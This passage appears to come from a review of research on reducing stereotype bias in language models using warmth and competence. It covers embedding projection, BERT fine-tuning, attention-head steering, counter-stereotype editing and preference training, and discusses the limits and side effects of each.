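Linear projection on warmth and competence barely helped. Nearly all the improvement came from partial projection, a variant meant to preserve the direction in words whose meaning includes it, as the meaning of "woman" includes gender. But partial projection also adds the same average vector to every word, which makes all the words more alike and could bring the rankings closer together whichever direction the researchers removed.

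The shared correction also made the embeddings less useful, reducing the share of analogies they solved in a standard test from 39% to 29%. Removing gender, race and age separately reduced it to 25%.

### The same idea in BERT

*A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model* (Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues, 2022) describes fine-tuning BERT to remove any link between people's names and words for warmth or competence. The training penalized any overlap between the embeddings of the names and the trait words, as well as large changes to what BERT had already learned.

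The training weakened stereotyped associations even for names it had not included. The effect size linking White names with warmth and Black names with coldness fell from 0.77 to −0.12, and the one for competence fell from 0.67 to −0.18. Neither link was significant afterwards. Stereotypes specific to Mexican American women, such as "feisty", also became weaker (from 0.50 to 0.08), although the training had not used those words. This is some evidence that training on broad traits can also reduce more specific stereotypes.

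Ungless and colleagues assumed throughout that people see the minority group as both cold and incompetent, which they admit is an oversimplification. This assumption leaves out the theory's most distinctive claim, that many subordinate groups seem warm. The omission matters more for the test than for the training, because the training penalized links to "warm" words as much as links to "cold" ones. The researchers also acknowledge that measurements inside a model do not always match how it behaves in use.

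Results on other tests were mixed. In *Social-Group-Agnostic Bias Mitigation via the Stereotype Content Model*, Omrani, Ziabari and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a larger version of BERT and measured how often it preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. A score of 50% would show no preference. On one benchmark, the score for religion improved from 67.6% to 60.2%, but the score for race worsened from 60.4% to 68.6%. On a second benchmark, race improved slightly. The researchers warn against treating a low score as evidence that the bias is gone.

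### What projection leaves behind

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that removing the gender direction mostly hides gender bias. After the correction, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 words most associated with women and the 500 most associated with men before the embeddings were corrected for gender bias, and had a program sort the words' corrected embeddings into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time. A classifier trained on the corrected embeddings of 1,000 words identified the original gender associations of 4,000 others 88.9% of the time. Software that screens résumés using corrected embeddings could therefore still learn to prefer words associated with men.

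Omrani and colleagues hoped that using a direction based on psychological theory would remove the bias itself and not just its most visible sign. Their main tests did not check whether words still clustered by group. The words probably would, since removing two of 300 dimensions leaves most similarities between words largely unchanged.

Projection has not worked well inside newer models either. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tried it on ten models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, using directions for gender, race, religion and profession. Removing a direction from one late layer reduced the model's preference for stereotyped sentences about that attribute in only 35% of runs. Removing it from the last five layers did so in 42.5%, while a random change might be expected to do so about half the time. They did not test directions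 for warmth and competence.

### SCoUT

Researchers can also use the theory to find where a model represents warmth and competence, then adjust those representations while it generates text. In *SCoUT*, Wu, Li and Xue (2026) first asked models which group in a pair was warmer, or which was more competent, using pairs drawn from 98 groups. They asked about each pair in both orders and repeated the question to get ten answers.

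To turn these choices into a ranking, they used a method that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. It gives each group a score u and a spread σ, which allows for inconsistent answers:

P(i chosen over j) = Φ[(uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)]

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. Suppose nurses have a warmth score of 1.2 with a spread of 0.6, and lawyers have a score of 0.2 with a spread of 0.8. The scores differ by 1, and the square root of the sum of the squared spreads is also 1, so the model should choose nurses in Φ(1), or about 84%, of comparisons.

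For Llama 3.1 70B, the scores correctly predicted about 95% of choices on pairs the researchers had set aside. For a DeepSeek model a tenth the size, they predicted 75% for competence and 69% for warmth. When the models reasoned first, their rankings agreed closely with one another, with average correlations of .97 for competence and .92 for warmth. Doctors and teachers ranked high on both traits, while housekeepers and southerners ranked high on warmth but low on competence.

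Comparisons separate groups better than ratings do. When the researchers asked for ratings, more than a third of the groups received the same warmth score. But comparisons force a choice, which can make slight preferences look strong, as in the study of Chinese regions.

The researchers then looked for the ranking in the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that draw information from other words in the passage. They trained a simple formula to predict each group's score from each head's numbers. The best predictions correlated with the scores at .83 for warmth and .90 for competence. To steer the model, they changed the numbers in the most predictive heads as it wrote:

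x′ = x + αw

Here x is a head's list of numbers, w is the direction that predicts the trait, and α sets how much of w steering adds to x. Projection instead removes a direction.

In one example, a CEO meeting a stranger was guarded when α was −50 and offered help when it was +50. For a larger test, the model wrote reviews of professors, and a classifier scored how communal (caring and supportive) the language made them seem:

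| Professors | α = −30 | No steering | α = +30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 36 | 61 | 91 |
| White women | 42 | 62 | 92 |
| Black men | 43 | 63 | 77 |
| Black women | 39 | 58 | 84 |
| Hispanic men | 57 | 49 | 86 |
| Hispanic women | 31 | 56 | 82 |
| Asian men | 34 | 61 | 92 |
| Asian women | 42 | 52 | 88 |
| Average | 40 | 58 | 87 |

The steering clearly changed how the model wrote, but did not make it treat the groups more equally. Without steering, White professors scored about 1 point higher than Black professors on average. With α at +30, the gap was about 11 points. Negative steering also moved the score for Hispanic men the wrong way, from 49 to 57.

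Wu and colleagues measured how steering affected communal language but gave only examples for competence, and they did not report whether it made the model worse at other tasks. They describe steering mainly as a check that they had found the right parts of the model. Steering can damage a model's writing. In *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025), a steered model completed a sentence about what men should always do with "the women should always allow the men to start the", which is hard to follow and no less sexist.

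### Changing the training text

Developers could also balance the text a model learns from, for example by adding a copy of each sentence with the group swapped, so that "the nurse finished her shift" also appears with "his". Ungless and colleagues cite a 2020 project by Webster and others that used this method to reduce links between gender and other words without making the models much less accurate. Swapping is easy for pronouns but harder for age or class. For example, changing "my grandfather remembers the war" to "my grandson remembers the war" may make the sentence false.

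Filtering out hostile text would miss flattering stereotypes. The filtering also has to be thorough, because in Hu and colleagues' experiment with partisan posts, removing half of the hostile sentences barely helped.

A third option is to train on text that contradicts stereotypes. Chand and colleagues tested a method called BiasEdit, which adjusts a model until it gives a stereotyped sentence and its opposite the same probability. One such pair, following "My neighbor is Hispanic", is "He doesn't speak English" and "He went to college and is a teacher".

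BiasEdit reduced the targeted bias in 72.5% of runs, more than projection or a prompt to avoid bias (45%). But its training sentences came from the same benchmark as the test, so some of the reduction may come from the models learning the benchmark. The size of the effect also varied widely between models.

Correcting one bias often affected others. Chand and colleagues used a score that combines a model's fairness with its ability to tell a sensible sentence from an irrelevant one. Across all four methods, including BiasEdit, this score improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly in 31.5% of tests of other biases. Some of the largest side effects concerned religion, for which the benchmark has only 78 examples.

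### Changing post-training

Most post-training already tries to reduce bias. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, tested what happens when it targets gender alone. They used direct preference optimization, which shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same question and trains it to favor the better one. For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity:

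−log σ(β × [log(b₁ / b₀) − log(c₁ / c₀)])

Here b₀ and b₁ are the probabilities of the better answer before and after training, c₀ and c₁ are those of the worse answer, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). β, set to 0.1 here, controls how strongly the difference counts. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the quantity falls from 0.69 to about 0.63.

The researchers made 7,694 pairs from BBQ questions about gender. One question mentions a male and a female preschool teacher and asks which is good at the job. The better answer is "Not answerable" because the question gives no other information. They then tested three small models, from Mistral, Meta and Alibaba, on nine kinds of bias.

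Overall accuracy rose for every kind of bias in all three models. But when questions gave too little information to answer, all three became significantly less accurate on physical appearance, and Meta's Llama also became less accurate on disability and sexual orientation. Accuracy on appearance improved when the questions gave enough information. The training may therefore have made the models more likely to pick a person in questions about appearance, even without enough information to do so.

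The overall gains probably look better than they are. Mistral's model often failed to answer in the required format before training, so part of its improvement came just from learning to follow instructions. The training and test questions also came from the same benchmark.

Changing the text and changing post-training can overlap. In 2025 work cited by Paraschou and colleagues, Wei and others generated morally ambiguous stories that controlled for gender, along with neutral judgments of the characters, and trained models on both. This reduced gender bias on BBQ. None of these experiments compared a rebalanced corpus with post-training in the same large model, so they cannot show which works better.

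### When a kinder portrayal does harm

A developer who made a model portray every subordinate group as warmer could strengthen some stereotypes. Older people, for example, are already stereotyped as warm but incapable. Making a model's older characters warmer would not make them seem more capable, and could encourage the pity that goes with helping people while excluding them.

More communal language is not always better for a professor. A review that praises her kindness to students instead of her research could hurt her chances of promotion. *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* (Davani, Dev and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "women are polite", which sounds positive but draws on a history of expecting women to serve others. This stereotype could affect which jobs a model recommends.

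Getting a model to portray a group as warmer might even lead it to portray the group as less competent. In all six models that Di and colleagues tested, Chinese regions with higher warmth ratings tended to have lower competence ratings. This correlation does not show that changing one trait would change the other, but it is a good reason to measure both. Wu and colleagues could have checked whether their warmer reviews also included less about the professors' ability. A better goal than warmth would be for models to describe equally qualified people as similarly warm and competent.

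### When a model needs the information

Removing a direction can remove useful information. Linear projection changes every word's vector, so "able" and "unable" lose part of what distinguishes them. Ungless and colleagues mostly avoided this by training the model to move the names away from the trait words. But a model still needs information about a stereotype to explain it to a history student.

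Treating groups identically can also be wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, note that the United States military draft applies only to men. They also argue that calling a Muslim a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions about when groups should be treated differently, and found that existing ways of reducing bias may backfire.

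Erasing race from a model could make its bias worse. Sun and colleagues reduced a small Llama model's bias by making it treat "black" as a race instead of a color. The change worked best in the early layers, perhaps because the later layers could then use what the model had learned about racism in post-training.

### Causes shared by society, data and models

Davani and colleagues argue that research on stereotypes in AI is too fragmented. More than half of the 4,140 papers they found on stereotypes in language technology mention gender, but only 16.4% mention region or nationality. They think researchers pay too little attention to mechanisms that may produce stereotypes in society, data and models alike, and that new stereotypes could therefore emerge as others decline.

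The side effects that Chand and Paraschou found make this worry more plausible, although those were changes in existing biases, not new ones. Davani and colleagues mainly propose a better way to describe a stereotype, in which researchers record the group, the trait, who holds the belief and in what context. That would help researchers choose what to test, but it does not identify the shared mechanisms or show how to change them.

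According to Fiske's theory, stereotypes about competence arise because people infer competence from status. If so, a group that loses status will start to seem less competent, and writers will describe it that way even if developers haven't listed it as a group to correct for. Correcting for warmth and competence in general should handle this better than correcting for particular groups, but it would leave the cause in place. Some remedies act on causes, such as making a manager depend on the people he judges or rewarding a model for trying groups it has overlooked. These change how a person or model makes a decision, but not what a model learns from its corpus. As long as the same groups hold the low-status jobs, new training text will probably contain the same associations, and developers will have to correct each new model.
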